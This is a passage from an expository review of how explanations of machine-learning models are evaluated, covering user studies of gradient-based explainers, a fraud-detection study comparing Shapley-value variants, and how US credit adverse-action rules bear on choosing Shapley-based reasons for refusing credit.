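In a second experiment, 48 people saw explanations from two models and chose the one they thought would perform better. When one model was accurate and the other used the silly rule, they chose correctly 95% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89% with plain gradients, which was not a significant difference. González and colleagues then replaced the silly model with a mediocre one, whose answers were closer to what people expect. This time, people chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients but 52% with Integrated Gradients,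 about the same as guessing. In half of the comments on Integrated Gradients in this condition, participants said that the highlighted words looked irrelevant.

These controls show that people shouldn't choose an explainer by testing it on a single accurate model. They don't prove that belief bias caused the reversal, because changing the model also changes the explanations, and explainers often rank differently on different models. Adding a distracting sentence without changing the model left Integrated Gradients slightly ahead. A cleaner test would use one model and compare questions where its answers match what people expect with questions where they don't.

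The experiments also don't show which explainer is more faithful. González and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients might have marked words the model used, and that an engineer could have understood them better than the participants did.

### Decisions about fraud and other risks

The most direct test is whether people make better decisions with an explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of Shapley value that differ only in what replaces an absent feature. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health.

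Participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons based on those attributions. They then judged whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. A control condition had no explanation.

The table shows two faithfulness scores and three odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.5 means 50% higher odds. The odds ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to showing no explanation, and the one for clarity is relative to the average explanation.

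| What replaces an absent feature | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| The mean | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Any value in a fixed range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Values from other cases (interventional) | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| The same, each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
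| Likely values given the present features (conditional) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Values that would give a chosen output | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

People found the two variants with the best deletion and insertion scores the most confusing. Across all eight variants, insertion score and clarity have a rank correlation of about −0.67, although eight points are too few to establish a trend.

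Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also looked at individual cases, controlling for difficulty and experience. Neither faithfulness nor sparsity scores predicted higher clarity or confidence. The researchers report that sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, but their sparsity measure falls as explanations get sparser. A negative coefficient therefore supports their interpretation only if they reversed the measure first.

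The interface may partly explain the weak link. The metrics score the attributions of all features, 54 in the fraud data, but participants saw only four. Two explanations could therefore get very different scores but look the same on screen.

No variant reliably improved accuracy, but the study can't rule out a useful gain, because the 95% interval for the odds ratio of the most accurate variant runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. Three variants clearly raised confidence, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see as a serious risk of *automation bias*, where people rely too much on a machine. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a warning sign. Average accuracy can hide over-reliance, because following the model more often raises accuracy when the model is right and lowers it when the model is wrong. Reporting the effect of explanations separately for cases where the model is wrong would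 show whether this happened.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Knowing how an explanation will be used can rule out some metrics before any experiment. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to state their principal reasons for turning down an applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

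As Shanklin and colleagues explain, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

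In a 2023 circular on AI credit models, the CFPB told lenders not to rely on its checklist of sample reasons for these notices when those reasons were inaccurate. It withdrew the circular in 2025. A 2026 rule removed the "effects test", which covered policies with discriminatory effects, from Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives the rule's effective date as July 21, 2026. According to Shanklin and colleagues, lenders must still give accurate reasons.

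That duty rules out choosing an explainer by clarity or confidence alone. It is also a reason against using conditional Shapley values, which raised confidence the most in the fraud study but can give credit to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

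1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved applicant's profile as the reference.
3. Divide the difference in score between the applicant and the reference among the factors, using Shapley values. The score is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse.
4. Name the $k$ factors with the largest contributions.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to picking the notice $N$ that does best on a version of faithfulness correlation:

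$$\operatorname*{corr}_{D \sim \kappa}\Big(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\; \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\Big).$$

Here $D$ is a random group of factors drawn with Kernel SHAP's weights $\kappa$, and $s(x^{\setminus D})$ is the score after those factors take the reference's values. A good notice names factors whose replacement tends to lower the score. The procedure always gets the best possible result on this test, so that result can't justify the procedure, and the choices behind the test have to be justified separately.

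The reference, meaning the applicants used for comparison, is the easier choice to justify, and it affects which shortfall is bigger. Suppose the model adds up points towards default, and the applicant has 2.0 points for a short credit history and 1.5 for using most of their credit limit. If the reference is applicants who were barely approved, and they average 1.6 for credit history and 0.7 for credit use, credit use is the bigger shortfall (0.8 against 0.4). If the reference is an excellent applicant with 0.2 and 0.3, credit history is bigger (1.8 against 1.2).

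Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line, because a notice should explain why the applicant fell short of approval. Nair and colleagues also allow this reference, but their example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. The regulation doesn't determine which reference to use, since one of the two methods in its official interpretation uses a reference near the approval line and the other uses the average of all applicants.

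Interactions between features are harder to explain. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the score only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 on their own and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
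| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the credit use figure is wrong, the applicant has no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than fixing either named factor. Ranking by the last column would not always solve this, because if either short history or high use were enough to add the full 4, improving only one would change nothing, and both would rank last.

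Comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of changing the named factors together, works better in both cases if the aim is to help applicants improve. In the first case, choosing factors by comprehensiveness would select late payments and one of the two interacting factors, which together produce a fall of 7. But this would leave out the other interacting factor, which matters just as much, and the rules forbid leaving out a principal reason.

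Grouping features creates another problem. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large contribution from revolving credit doesn't show whether the notice should name high use, a high balance or a low limit. The Shapley values of single features also don't generally add up to the value of their group. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero reference, each feature gets 1/3, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ sum to 2/3, but they get 1/2 when treated as one feature.

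Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports using a reference near the approval line but doesn't justify ranking reasons by Shapley contribution when factors interact. A lender could test part of this question by sending applicants notices from different procedures and counting how many applicants find errors or later qualify for credit.
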